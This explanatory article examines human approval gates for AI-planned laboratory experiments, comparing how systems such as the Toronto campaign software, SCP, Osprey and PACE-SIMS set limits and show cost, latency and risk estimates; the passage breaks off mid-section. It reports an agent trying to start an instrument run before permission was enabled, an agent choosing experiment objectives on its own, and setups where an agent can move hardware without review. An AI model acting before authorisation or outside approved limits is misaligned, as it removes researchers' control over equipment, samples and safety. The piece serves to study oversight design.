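# Human approval of AI-generated experiment plans: what risk and cost estimates shown before execution can and cannot guarantee

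## What is an approval gate for an AI-written experiment plan?

An approval gate stops a plan or action from proceeding until an authorised reviewer approves it. In a laboratory that uses artificial intelligence (AI), the plan is usually a sequence of physical steps that specifies which samples to take, what to mix with them, which instrument to run and at what settings. An AI system writes the sequence, a person reads a summary of it on a screen, and robots or instruments start work once the person approves. Some systems also display estimates of time, cost and risk beside the plan. A gate can reliably block unapproved plans even when those estimates are poor or absent, so the fact that a gate works is weak evidence that an approved plan is good.

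### From a request to a running instrument

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), published in November by a University of Toronto group, gives a well-documented example. The group wanted to know which oxidising agent best turns p-toluidine, a simple organic compound, into an azo dye. Software built on the language model Claude Opus 5 proposed testing six oxidising systems at four strengths each, plus four controls, in 28 small wells on a plastic plate. Chemists reviewed the design. People then pipetted the mixtures by hand, left the plate on a shaker for 16 hours, stopped the reactions, filtered every well into a fresh plate and loaded that plate into a liquid chromatograph coupled to a mass spectrometer. This instrument separates a mixture into its components and then measures the masses of their molecules.

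The software could then take over the measuring, with a person's approval. The researcher described the goal in a chat window, and an Approve/Deny panel appeared there. It listed the wells the software could measure, the objective as the software had worded it from the researcher's message, the analytical method, and a budget of 20 injections (an injection is one run of one sample). Clicking "Deny" would have left the plan as a draft. Clicking "Approve", as the researcher did, began a loop in which the instrument ran a sample and the software read the result, picked another well and submitted it. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the software submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

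A series of measurements towards one objective, like this one, is called a campaign. The wells, method and budget on the panel are the approved limits, which a person signs and within which the AI system may act without asking again. Enforced limits are those that software or hardware applies regardless of what the AI system proposes. In Toronto the approved limits were also enforced, because separate programs checked each request against them before anything reached the instrument. The two can differ. For example, a maximum dose written on a form that no program reads is approved but not enforced.

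The checks refused or deferred 12 of the 465 actions that the AI system attempted in the main campaign room. Most of these were routine cases in which the request was a repeat, the wells were already in the queue, or someone else was using the instrument. In one case, of the kind an approval gate is meant to catch, the system tried to start an injection before the researcher had switched on its permission to run anything. The software blocked the attempt, and the system posted its request in the project room for the researcher to look at.

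### Agents, robots and laboratories for hire

The AI system here is a language-model agent. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it call tools, returns the results, and repeats this until the task is finished. The tools in Toronto included a literature search, routines that find peaks in a measurement, and a command that submits a well. The agent's output is always a request, and ordinary programs around it determine whether the request has any physical effect.

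Plans can be more elaborate than a list of wells. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes a system in which a scientist types a request, such as to add three reagents to a flask, mix them for 20 seconds and analyse the solution. The agent returns a diagram in which boxes stand for tasks and arrows for dependencies, which require one task to finish, or deliver something, before another can start. Actions that only read information run immediately, while anything that changes the state of the laboratory needs the user's explicit approval. Over 65 trials in simulated laboratories, 97% of the agent's first attempts needed no correction. One of the faulty plans went straight to mixing colours without fetching a beaker, an error a reviewer could catch on the diagram only by noticing that a box was missing.

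An agent may also draw up several complete candidate plans for the same goal and let a person choose among them. The Science Context Protocol (*SCP*, 2025) ranks the candidates and attaches coarse estimates of their cost, experimental risk and latency (the time from starting a plan to having its result, including any wait for instruments).

Liquid-handling robots do much of the physical work, drawing up measured volumes and dispensing them into tubes or wells. Michigan Public's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026) describes a room of them at Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, where a track carries equipment between one-armed machines. Scientists there use AI to translate experimental designs into instructions for the robots.

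King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term "self-driving laboratory" for a laboratory that autonomously selects, executes and analyses physical experiments within a defined domain, using the results of each round to determine the next. King traces this design to Eve, a drug-screening system of the 2010s. He traces the broader idea of a machine scientist to Eve's predecessor, Adam, which formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with its own robotics. The Toronto system automates only part of this cycle, since people prepared the plate.

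A cloud laboratory sells remote access to such equipment. Ginkgo opened one in March 2026, with prices starting at $39 a run according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Customers submit an experiment online, receive a cost estimate, and decide whether to proceed. That decision is also an approval gate, though the customer may never have seen the machines. Ginkgo Cloud Lab lists a price and a turnaround time for each standard procedure, so the customer has estimates of cost and latency before the experiment starts.

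Nobody seems to have counted how many laboratories now work in these ways, but press reports from 2026 give some idea. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* follows the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test battery materials through the night while an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. When a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, an alert wakes a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem from bed. The same article describes dozens of experiments running at once at Ginkgo on a Sunday in February, some suggested that day by visitors typing plain-language commands. For one project, OpenAI had Ginkgo's robots run more than 36,000 reactions designed by an OpenAI model. Demand from outside customers looks more modest, since Ginkgo's cloud laboratory was getting a handful of new inquiries a day.

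Anthropic has released an early version of a shared specification that lets agents operate laboratory devices, and Tecan, a manufacturer of liquid-handling robots, is adding support for it. Agents still need expert oversight. When protein samples foamed in a test at the drug company Genentech, researchers had to guide the agent to identify the resulting errors as physical failures rather than software bugs.

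### Why review comes before execution

A programmer can often correct faulty code and run it again, but a laboratory that runs a faulty plan may use up its only sample. *AEGIS* (2026) presents a program that checks plans for a widely used liquid-handling robot. Its test set contains plans with deliberately planted errors, including a missing mixture of ingredients, a dilution series that runs in the wrong direction, and a pipette tip shared between a DNA sample and the control that must contain no DNA. A robot can carry out any of these plans without interruption, and the mistake then shows up in the data, after the reagents have been used.

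Other mistakes damage the equipment. Google has built agents that plan experiments on a liquid-handling robot. According to *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report on that work, the software rules out needle crashes, pipettes drawing air, and containers that do not match the plan before it sends a command. Researchers still review the plans and supervise the robot.

People can also be hurt. In January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers when roughly 10 grams of an explosive nickel compound detonated. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but only verbally. The larger batch did not require anyone's approval, and nothing else prevented it.

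Experimental risk covers the chance and the size of a bad result, which may be harm to people, damage to equipment, lost samples, an experiment that fails to answer its question, or misuse of the laboratory to make something dangerous. These are different kinds of risk, so a single figure for "risk" means little until someone says which kind it refers to.

Even if a poor plan harms nothing, it takes up time on an instrument that other people need. Liu and colleagues assumed 15 minutes per injection when they later simulated their instrument. At that rate, one pass over a 28-well plate takes seven hours, and someone else loses a day's measurements.

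Stopping a bad run halfway is a weak substitute for reviewing the plan beforehand. The Toronto group's emergency stop blocks further submissions but does not interrupt an injection already under way, and the group never needed to use it in the physical campaign.

### Advance approval before AI

Laboratories required approval for some experiments long before AI wrote the plans. A student who wants to try a dangerous reaction asks a supervisor first, and since 1990 the US laboratory safety standard has required employers to specify in writing which operations need prior approval. Committees review hazards and ethical questions that extend beyond a single laboratory. Since 1976, the US National Institutes of Health has required institutions it funds to have such a committee for recombinant-DNA research, which joins genetic material from different sources. Federal law has required similar committees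 for much animal research since 1985.

Approvals of this sort typically cover a named scientist and a type of work, often for a year or more, and leave the details of each run to the people doing it. An approval gate for an AI-written plan covers a single campaign or run, and passing it may take a few seconds. The gate adds to the older system without replacing it, because the committee that approved the project has not read the robot's instructions, and the researcher who approves those instructions may have no authority over the project's hazards.

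An informal kind of review is also disappearing. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State, a scientist who wanted to use an automated robot called Big Kahuna had to work out the steps with an engineer, which could take weeks, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026). The engineer's role was to help translate the experiment into steps for the robot, but this also meant that someone who understood the machine went through every plan. The laboratory's new agent, AutoLabs, does the translation itself. It turned all five of its test experiments into robot instructions, but R&D World reports that the physical robot could fully execute only two of them.

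The human role can shrink further. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026), one language model converts a written procedure into robot commands, a second model from a different company checks the conversion, and the researcher handles only final confirmation and execution. The researcher or the checking model must now catch any problems the engineer used to notice.

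### Three promises

When a laboratory says that a human approves every experiment, listeners may hear any of three promises.

In its narrowest sense, an approval gate provides authorisation, meaning that nothing runs without permission. This depends on software and access rights, and a laboratory can test it by trying to start a run without approval.

Approval is informed if the person who clicks "Approve" knows what matters about the plan, including what could go wrong and how likely that is. A log of clicks cannot show this, because informed and careless clicks leave the same record. Testing it requires asking reviewers what they understood or giving them plans with known faults.

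The outcome promise is that the experiment will be safe, on time and on budget. Only results can show whether that promise is reliable, and one good result is weak evidence, because a plan with a one-in-ten chance of ruining the samples will usually leave them intact.

Even if the gate blocks every unapproved plan, the reviewer may be poorly informed, and a well-informed reviewer can still approve a sensible plan that fails through bad luck.

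In the Toronto campaign, authorisation held up best. The agent never used an unapproved method or exceeded its budget, and its one attempt to act before the researcher had enabled it failed. But not every permission went through the panel. Eleven single injections ran before the researcher approved the campaign, under a separate switch that allows individual runs. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign record, outside the approval step. It is fair to say that the promise held, because the researcher had the authority to make the change, but for the rest of the campaign the limit in force differed from the one on the panel. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit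 would have been enough.

The panel offered much less by way of information. It showed the wells, objective, method and budget, which define what the agent may do, but not the chance that a sample is bad or any assessment of chemical hazard. Liu and colleagues state that their checks are operational rather than chemical. A reviewer also cannot easily tell from a method how it will affect the data. The samples were about 86% acetonitrile, a solvent, while the separation began at 5%. This mismatch distorted the early peaks so badly that the group could not reliably quantify the starting material from its ultraviolet signal, so they ranked the oxidants by a mass-spectrometry signal instead. The missing information mattered less here than it might have, because chemists had already reviewed the design and the group had filled the plate itself. A cloud laboratory's customer would have little besides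 a similar panel on which to base a decision.

The experiment answered its main question, with potassium permanganate beating every other oxidant by a wide margin. But two of the 28 wells gave no usable data. Since each condition had only one well, there is no result for the strongest mixture with the oxidant Oxone or for one of the bleach-based mixtures. The agent flagged both wells as possible failed transfers, and chemists agreed. People had transferred those samples by hand before the researcher clicked "Approve". The software was checking the agent's requests, which had no errors.

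## How does a planning system rank plans and produce its estimates?

The Toronto panel set limits on a campaign but gave the reviewer no estimates. The Science Context Protocol (SCP), an open standard that Shanghai AI Laboratory released in December 2025, does provide estimates. Its published description clearly explains the steps from a request to a ranked list of plans, but gives almost no information about how the estimates are produced.

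### From a request to a running plan

An SCP network has a central program, the Hub, and many servers, each running some instruments or software tools. Servers register their tools with the Hub and report regularly on whether they are working. In the process the *SCP* paper describes, a researcher types a goal, such as finding the best way to synthesise a compound and measure its activity. AI models turn this goal into candidate task graphs. These are diagrams of tasks and dependencies like the one in the previous section, except that some tasks may be computations.

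The Hub then checks each candidate against the current state of the network to see whether the instruments are available, the data are ready, the user has permission to use them, and the plan fits the budget. Another module forecasts resource use and warns if a plan would overload an instrument or exhaust a computing budget. The Hub ranks the plans it could execute and presents the best few, with their dependencies and "coarse estimates" of latency, cost and experimental risk.

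Once someone selects a plan, the Hub compiles it into a task graph in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Each entry specifies one operation, with the tool, its settings, the expected output and the steps that must come first. The Hub stores this file as the record of the plan, checks the preconditions again, and sends the steps to the servers in dependency order. It can pause or abort the remaining steps if a result or sensor reading looks wrong. The paper does not list the estimates among the file's contents, so a laboratory that wants to compare them with the outcome may have to save them separately.

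Either a human researcher or a "higher-level AI scientist", meaning another AI system, chooses from the Hub's ranked plans. When an AI system chooses, no person has to look at the estimates. Users can also bypass the planner and compose a workflow by hand, but the paper does not specify whether such a workflow still gets estimates.

The paper's first case study has no selection step. A researcher asks for a test that uses PCR, a method of copying DNA, to verify that a gene has been knocked out. One program writes the protocol, another converts it into instrument commands, and the system sends these to the instruments automatically. The case study doesn't mention a review, but this may only be an omission in a short illustration. In the second case study, the system reproduces a procedure from an uploaded document, and review is optional. None of the four case studies describes a person choosing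 among ranked plans.

### What SCP leaves open

The SCP paper gives no formula for ranking plans. It does not explain how the Hub weighs a cheap, slow plan against a fast, expensive one, or whether a rule or a language model produces the order. It gives no scale for experimental risk and does not specify which kind of risk it means. In the paper's longer account of how a researcher uses the system, the three plans shown come with estimated duration, resource usage and predicted outcomes, but no risk estimate.

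The code repository, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Scientific Intelligence Context Protocol (SCP)*, does not give a ranking rule or risk scale either. Its front page repeats that the Hub returns the top three plans and runs the one the user selects. The experiment parameters it lists include a priority of high, medium or low, but no field for cost or risk. A later version of the front page, from a copy stored in August 2026, still has no ranking rule or risk scale. It describes a larger system, with more than 2,200 tools instead of 1,600 and a library of 206 ready-made "skills". The developers tested the skills against live servers, which shows that the calls work.

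None of this material compares the estimates with real runs either. The Hub logs how long each server takes to respond, so at least some of the data needed to check the latency estimates should already exist.

The paper gives exact selection criteria elsewhere, in a drug-screening example. The software starts with 50 molecules and keeps the six with a drug-likeness score of at least 0.6 and a predicted toxicity measure of at least 3.0 (higher is safer). A further threshold on how tightly they bind to a protein reduces these to two. Readers can therefore see why any molecule was rejected, but nobody outside the project can see why a plan was rejected.

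### What the estimates could be computed from

Latency is the easiest of the displayed quantities to compute. The software needs the duration of each step, the dependencies between steps, and the number of samples each machine can hold. If machines were unlimited, latency would be the total duration of the longest chain of dependent steps. In real laboratories, steps have to queue for machines, so the software has to find a schedule.

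*Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators* (McDannald, Tisaranni and Joress, 2026) treats laboratory scheduling as a job-shop problem, a standard problem in which jobs compete for machines. The robotic platform it describes, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals of metal and organic molecules. Dispensing the ingredients takes one minute, and the reaction takes between 30 minutes and 48 hours. A wash cycle takes just over 25 hours, including 24 hours when the vial stands in a rack. Drying takes another 24 hours.

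Most of that time is spent on waits of a length fixed in advance. For example, the AI agent chooses the reaction time as one of the variables in the experiment. Because these durations are instructions, they should be accurate unless something breaks.

Time spent in the queue is harder to predict. The robot arm moves one vial at a time, and the centrifuge holds six. Each of the eight heating blocks holds four vials, and reactions that share a block must run at the same temperature and end together. A sample that needs a different temperature may have to wait for another block, so its latency depends on what else the laboratory is running. McDannald and colleagues' software took about 28 seconds to schedule 16 syntheses, and 1.4 seconds to reschedule the remaining work when eight more arrived. Because the schedule can change this quickly, a latency estimate on a plan card could be out of date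 before the reviewer finishes reading it.

Even an optimal schedule may not determine when a particular sample will be ready. In the second schedule, the software could schedule some earlier samples to dry at any point in a window of about 84 hours without changing the total time. The durations are also "fixed and approximate", as McDannald and colleagues put it. When running, the platform starts each task once the tasks before it have finished and the machine is free, rather than relying on those durations.

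The simplest way to estimate cost is to multiply the quantities in the task graph by their listed prices and add a charge for instrument time. This is easy for a cloud laboratory with fixed prices, like Ginkgo's. A university laboratory may have no price for an hour on its own robot, or for a protein that a student spent a month purifying. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) also allows "cost" to mean money, time, computation, staff effort, risk, regulatory burden or a weighted mixture of them. The SCP paper gives no unit for cost. If a planner includes risk in its cost figure and also displays risk separately, the reviewer may count risk twice.

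Experimental risk is the hardest to estimate because it requires several kinds of data, some of which may not exist. A planner could start estimating harm to people and damage to equipment from information about the instruments. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each instrument publish a machine-readable card listing its capabilities, each with an estimated duration, physical limits, a safety class from S0 to S3, and a flag showing whether the operation is reversible. The paper's sample card, for an X-ray instrument that identifies crystals, puts a scan in class S1, marks it reversible, and requires the shutter and door interlocks. A planner could fill in much of a plan's card from these fields.

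A plan's risk rating could not just be the worst safety class among its steps, because a vial may leave a heater within the heater's limits and still be too hot for the next instrument. Zhu and colleagues assign such cases to a coordinating program with access to the whole workflow, since no single instrument has the necessary information. Their proposal was only a specification when they published it in June 2026. They also say that SCP lacks safety classes and machine-checked physical limits. The claim about limits needs some qualification, because in SCP's second case study a program checks every setting against the instruments' safety limits, though the SCP paper does not explain where those limits come from.

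Software can also check a plan against the state of the laboratory. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system applied to a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan. A scientist or an agent writes the experiment as a short specification. A compiler compares this with what the devices can do and their current state, turns it into a graph of tasks, and passes it to a scheduler. The system repeats its checks during the run. These yes-or-no checks can rule out an impossible plan, but they don't indicate how likely the remaining plans are to fail.

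According to *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), planners typically handle equipment failures, maintenance windows and safety limits with ad hoc filters, outside the calculation that picks the best experiment. Once a plan passes the filters, its rank doesn't depend on how narrowly it passed.

No instrument's card lists the chance that an experiment will fail to answer its question. A planner could estimate that chance from the laboratory's records of similar runs or, if there are none, prompt a language model for a judgement. Zhang and colleagues report that planners built on language models have poorly calibrated uncertainty. Estimates are well calibrated when, for example, events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. A reviewer who sees "low risk" on a card cannot tell whether it came from hazard data, past failures or a language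 model's judgement of the text.

### Putting the plans in order

Since SCP's rule is unpublished, the best guide is the general form that such rules take. The survey *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) models the planner's choice as a constrained optimisation:

π* = arg min C(π), subject to V(π, h) ≥ θ

Here π is a candidate plan, C(π) is its cost, and V(π, h) is its validity as a test of the hypothesis h. The planner discards any plan whose validity falls below the threshold θ, however low its cost, and selects π*, the remaining plan with the lowest cost. How far a plan exceeds the threshold does not affect the choice. Latency and risk affect it only if someone has included them in C or added further constraints.

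V is the difficult part, because a plan can be specific, feasible and cheap and still be a bad test. Suppose every treated sample sits at the edge of a plate, where liquid evaporates faster, and every control sits in the middle. A difference between the groups might then come from evaporation. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, systems that check whether a hypothesis is testable tend to check its surface form, such as whether it is specific and could in principle be false. They don't check for confounded comparisons like this one, or for experiments with too few repeats to detect an effect. A planner whose V measures only surface form will accept bad designs, and because it minimises cost, it may well rank them above better ones, since leaving out repeats and controls is an easy way to make an experiment cheaper.

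A planner can instead add everything into a single score. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives this form for self-driving laboratories, which choose the experiment a with the highest value of

E[U(y, a)] + η I(ω; Yₐ | D) − λ Cost(a) − κ Risk(a)

The first term is the expected usefulness of the result y. The second is the information the experiment should provide about the unknown quantity ω, given the data D so far. The weights η, λ and κ determine how information, cost, risk and usefulness trade off against each other. Under this rule, a plan's low cost can offset somewhat higher risk, whereas a threshold would exclude the plan outright. The rule also requires someone to decide how much money a given amount of risk is worth, and a reviewer who sees only the final ranking cannot tell what that person decided.

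Scores of this kind have another weakness if they cover only the next few steps. Some steps, such as setting up a better assay, yield no information themselves but make a later measurement possible. Hassoon and Dredze prove that a planner can do arbitrarily badly in such cases if it ranks actions by the information they yield, relative to cost, within a fixed number of steps.

As a numerical example of their construction, suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer and a crude measurement, costing 1 unit, is right 55% of the time. Two preparatory steps at 10 units each would make possible an exact measurement that also costs 1 unit. The preparatory route costs 21 units in total, while repeating the crude measurement until one answer is 95% likely costs about 136 units on average. A planner that looks one step ahead still chooses the crude measurement every time, because the first preparatory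 step yields no information and so scores zero. A planner that looks further ahead would solve this case, but any planner with a fixed horizon will fail in the same way if the chain of preparatory steps is long enough.

Hassoon and Dredze built these cases to expose the problem and do not claim that they are common in real laboratories. The proof does not cover every planner, since a language model might favour the preparatory step for other reasons. SCP avoids the problem by ranking whole plans, as long as each plan includes the measurement that the preparation makes possible. But a planner with a short horizon may never list the better plan, and a reviewer at the approval gate who sees only poor plans has no particular reason to suspect that a better one is missing.

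### Three plans for one assay

An invented example shows how much can depend on these choices. A laboratory wants to know what concentration of a compound halves the activity of an enzyme. A robot mixes the two in small wells and an instrument measures the activity. Materials other than the enzyme cost $4 per well and the equipment costs $60 an hour. Each plate has to wait two hours for the equipment. The planner ranks by cost, and the reviewer sees this card:

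| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 8 concentrations, one well each, plus 4 controls | 8 concentrations, three wells each, plus 12 controls | 12-well pilot to find the right amount of enzyme, then Plan B |
| Dependencies | Mix, then measure | Mix, then measure | Main plate waits for pilot result |
| Latency | 3 hours | 3.5 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Cost | $108 | $234 | $342 |
| Experimental risk | Low | Low | Medium |

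Most of the latency shown for each plan is time spent waiting for equipment. Plan A needs one hour of work, Plan B an hour and a half, and Plan C two and a half hours across two plates. If the equipment were free, Plan C would take less time than the card shows for Plan A.

The dependency row shows that the main plate in Plan C waits for the pilot, but not who reads the pilot result or what happens if no amount of enzyme works well. The 6.5-hour estimate assumes that someone or something immediately reads the result and decides how to proceed.

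The cost row leaves out the enzyme, which the laboratory purified itself, because the planner has no price for it. The laboratory has enough enzyme for 60 wells. Plan A uses 12 wells, Plan B 36 and Plan C 48. If Plan A fails, the laboratory can still run Plan C, but if Plan B fails, the remaining enzyme will fill only 24 wells, too few to repeat Plan B.

In this example, a plan is labeled low risk if it leaves more than a third of the enzyme stock and medium risk otherwise. Low stock is worth warning about, but the card does not explain the rule, and a reviewer might easily take "medium" to mean that Plan C is more dangerous or more likely to fail.

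Plan C is the most likely to work. Suppose an experienced chemist puts the chance of a usable answer at 50% for Plan A, 75% for Plan B and 90% for Plan C, and the planner uses these figures as its measure of validity. With a threshold of 50%, the cheapest acceptable plan is A. With a threshold of 70%, it is B, and at 80% only C is acceptable.

A single score is just as sensitive. If the planner multiplies the value of an answer by the chance of getting one and subtracts the cost on the card, Plan A ranks first when an answer is worth $400, Plan B when it is worth $600, and Plan C when it is worth $1,000. The card shows neither the chemist's percentages nor the value of an answer, so the reviewer would see the same estimates in all three cases, with a different plan at the top.

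## What does a scientist agree to by approving?

Approving any of the three enzyme plans would start one or two plates of work. In other systems, one approval can cover as little as a single command to one device, or as much as thousands of reactions that nobody has designed yet. The makers of these systems give different reasons for the scope they chose.

### One action at a time

The agent that Angelopoulos and colleagues built, which draws plans as boxes and arrows, works inside laboratory software called the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS). It reaches the laboratory through more than 40 software tools and asks for approval only before using one that changes something. Angelopoulos and colleagues say this is for safety.

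A single tool call can start many physical steps that the user does not see in advance. In one demonstration, the user told the agent to run 30 colour-mixing experiments aimed at a particular shade. The agent loaded the simulated laboratory, registered the plan and submitted all 30 experiments in one call. An optimisation program then chose the settings for each experiment, varying ten quantities such as the volume of each dye and the mixing time. The user had agreed to this search procedure without seeing any particular mixture before it ran.

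The scientist may also be agreeing to the agent's guesses. When Angelopoulos and colleagues asked for a campaign to optimise a crystallisation process, the agent's first plan maximised yield alone. The published process it was meant to reproduce also optimises purity and the removal of impurities. The request had not specified the objectives, so the agent chose them itself. The plan was valid, and every action in it would have looked reasonable on its own. When the agent had a tool for asking questions, it noticed that the objectives were missing and asked the scientist for them before writing the plan.

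Whoever writes an agent's tools decides how much counts as one action. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois. It advises developers to give an agent one tool that acquires an image, instead of separate tools that move motors, control shutters and collect detector data. Agents behave more predictably with a few high-level tools. The operator also gets one approval request where there might have been several, and has to trust the tool's code to carry out the steps in a safe order.

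Du and colleagues are not entirely consistent about which actions a person should confirm. In one passage they recommend a confirmation mode for anything that changes an instrument's state, but in another they require confirmation for "consequential or irreversible" actions. Moving a sample stage by a millimetre changes the instrument's state, but the operator can usually move it back. A laboratory that adopts this advice still has to decide whether such a move needs confirmation.

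An agent's commands can also go unreviewed when one program relies on another to ask for approval. BAIT MCP, a program in use at the Advanced Photon Source, passes an agent's commands to the software that runs the instruments and deliberately has no approval step. Du and colleagues argue that approval belongs in the program the operator is looking at, because separate approval steps in every tool server would behave inconsistently and the operator would not see them. They acknowledge that if someone connects an agent program with no approval step of its own, the agent can move hardware without review.

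An agent with long-term memory may have a note that the user approved a similar scan last week. Du and colleagues say that an agent must never use a remembered approval in place of the actual authorisation record.

### The whole plan before the first step

A reviewer who approves one action at a time may not know what comes next. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) designed *Osprey*, a framework for particle accelerators and similar facilities, around this problem. Many agents make one tool call, look at the result and then choose another. Hellert and colleagues argue that such agents can lose track of the goal or overlook a dependency, and that they leave few natural points for a person to step in before a costly or irreversible action. Osprey therefore writes a complete plan before it calls any tool. The plan shows which outputs each step needs from earlier steps, and the user can approve,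 edit or reject individual steps.

Plan review in Osprey is optional, and a short typed command turns it on while the system is running. The Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility in Berkeley that uses Osprey in its control room, has a stricter rule that requires explicit human approval for every step that controls the machine.

Even a complete plan can leave important details open. In one example, an operator wanted to know how the size of the electron beam changes as certain magnet arrays open and close. Osprey planned to look up the range of openings in the facility's records, write a script to sweep through that range in 30 points and back, run the script, and plot the results. When the operator read the plan, Osprey had not yet looked up the range or written the script. Approving the plan cannot cover those details, so Osprey can pause again to show the generated code before running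 it.

Ievlev, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *PACE-SIMS*, had a particular reason to review plans carefully. Their instrument destroys the spot it measures, so nobody can repeat a failed measurement in the same place. It fires a beam of ions at the sample's surface and weighs the fragments that come off, which reveals the material's composition layer by layer.

Their design has two reviews. The researcher describes the scientific questions, the samples and the data quality required, and an agent drafts a plan. The first review covers whether the planned measurements are the right ones to answer the questions. The agent then turns the plan into an executable notebook containing safety limits, settings and a sequence of steps. The second review covers whether the notebook is safe to run on the instrument, beginning with the limits. If the notebook passes, the researcher starts the run by hand.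 Separating the reviews makes sense because a plan's safety doesn't establish its scientific value, and even a scientifically good plan may drive a stage into a detector.

The agent writes the limits, the researcher approves them, and a state machine, which is a program that moves between a fixed set of conditions according to fixed rules, enforces them. The agent cannot command the instrument directly. It writes its decision to a shared record, and the state machine determines when it can safely apply the change. Ievlev and colleagues compare the limits to a contract that the researcher signed before anything ran. Because the agent wrote the limits, the protection depends on the researcher reading them before approving.

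In the published test, the researcher evidently checked the plan for more than hazards. The review took twelve turns of conversation and fixed several faults. A draft limit on the height of the stage would have blocked access to every sample position, and the planned order of measurements would have allowed settings to change between repeats on the same sample. The researcher and the agent also confirmed which sample was in which position, because the data would not have revealed a mix-up. These corrections mostly protected the experiment's validity, and a reviewer looking only for hazards could have missed them.

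The supplement, however, describes the gates differently from the paper. According to the supplement, the agent confirmed at the first gate that all 144 positions were unused and that it had no access to earlier results. The researcher approved the plan at the second gate, before the agent generated the notebook. The supplement mentions no separate review of the notebook. If there was none, the researcher approved the limits as described in the conversation, without checking that the notebook contained the same numbers.

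The approval covered 24 main measurements on four thin films of tungsten oxide and the agent's possible responses to each result. The agent could accept the measurement, correct a setting by a fixed formula and remeasure at a spare spot, repeat once with the same settings, or stop and call the researcher. The run lasted 8.1 hours and included 35 measurements: the 24 main ones, six for tuning and reference, and five repeats.

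Three of the repeats followed corrections to the sputtering time (how long the beam digs between readings). The plan had assumed that one time would suit all four films. Each film was supposed to yield 50 to 60 data points, but the second gave 48, the third 66 and the fourth 45. The correction formula multiplies the existing time by the measured number of points and divides by the target. For the third film, taking the middle of the range as the target gives 11 × 66/55 = 13.2, and the agent raised the setting from 11 to 13. The researcher had approved the formula and the range, and did not need to approve the new setting.

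The other two repeats followed a fault in the ion source. The agent repeated the measurement once, as the plan allowed, and the signal was about 30% low. The agent then stopped and called for help. An operator realigned the source, and the next attempt passed.

Ievlev and colleagues report that the run took less than two hours of the researcher's attention in their abstract, and roughly two hours in their conclusions. Their breakdown of 20 to 30 minutes of planning, about 40 minutes during the run and about an hour of analysis adds up to two hours or slightly more. They also report that nobody intervened at the instrument in the final 6.7 hours. According to the event log, the researcher still sent occasional instructions during that time, and did not tell the agent to finish on its own until 6 hours and 40 minutes into the run. The test is therefore better evidence for light supervision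 than for leaving the instrument alone all day.

Researchers can also change an approved plan during a PACE-SIMS run. They type an instruction, the agent translates it, and the state machine applies it within the safety limits. The change goes into the same record as everything else.

### A campaign with no fixed steps

The Toronto approval panel was broader than the plan in PACE-SIMS because the panel didn't list a sequence of measurements. The wells, method and budget were fixed, but the agent decided what to measure next after each result. At one point it did this for more than eight hours without a message from the researcher. Liu and colleagues reason that these decisions need scientific expertise but come up constantly, so a person should step in only for exceptional ones.

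The software refused or deferred 12 requests. Nine never left the laboratory server, and a separate program on the instrument's own computer rejected the other three because the instrument was busy or its queue was full. None of the 12 was an attempt to use an unapproved well or method or to exceed the budget. This is a good sign about the agent, but it also means the campaign barely tested the limits on the panel.

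The researcher did change a limit outside the approval step, raising the budget to 30 injections. The researcher also told the agent to measure every well, which probably mattered more than the new number. Originally, the agent could decide which wells were worth measuring, but after this instruction it could choose only the order and which wells to repeat. A log that recorded only the new budget would omit most of this change.

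The budget can also affect how an agent works. Liu and colleagues later ran the same agent in 23 campaigns on a simulated instrument that returned the archived data for whichever well it picked. Budgets ranged from 1 to 28 injections. No campaign with a budget of one or two injections found the best well, but two of the three with four did, as did every campaign with eight or more. The agent typically reached the best well around its seventh injection. But with a budget of 28, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one on its 21st.

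Liu and colleagues ran only one campaign at 28 injections, so the slowdown may not be typical. If it is, a reviewer who approves a generous budget to be safe may wait longer for the main answer. Approving two injections to save instrument time may produce no useful answer. The approval panel showed the budget but not these effects. Liu and colleagues conclude that an expert should set the budget deliberately, and that the objective should make clear whether the priority is a quick answer or full coverage.

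Approving the campaign did not include approving the chemistry, because the software checks do not assess whether a proposed experiment is hazardous. In this case, the reactions were over before the panel appeared. If a later version of the agent chooses which reactions to run, as the group intends, a reviewer would learn much less about the danger from the same four items on a panel. The group suggests having a chemical-safety agent assess the hazards before anyone approves the limits.

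### Approving the rules for experiments

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a workflow with no step at which a person approves an individual plate of reactions. The project, which OpenAI ran with Ginkgo Bioworks, aimed to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents without living cells. In each of six rounds over six months, the language model GPT-5 designed the plates, software checked the designs, and Ginkgo's robots ran the experiments.

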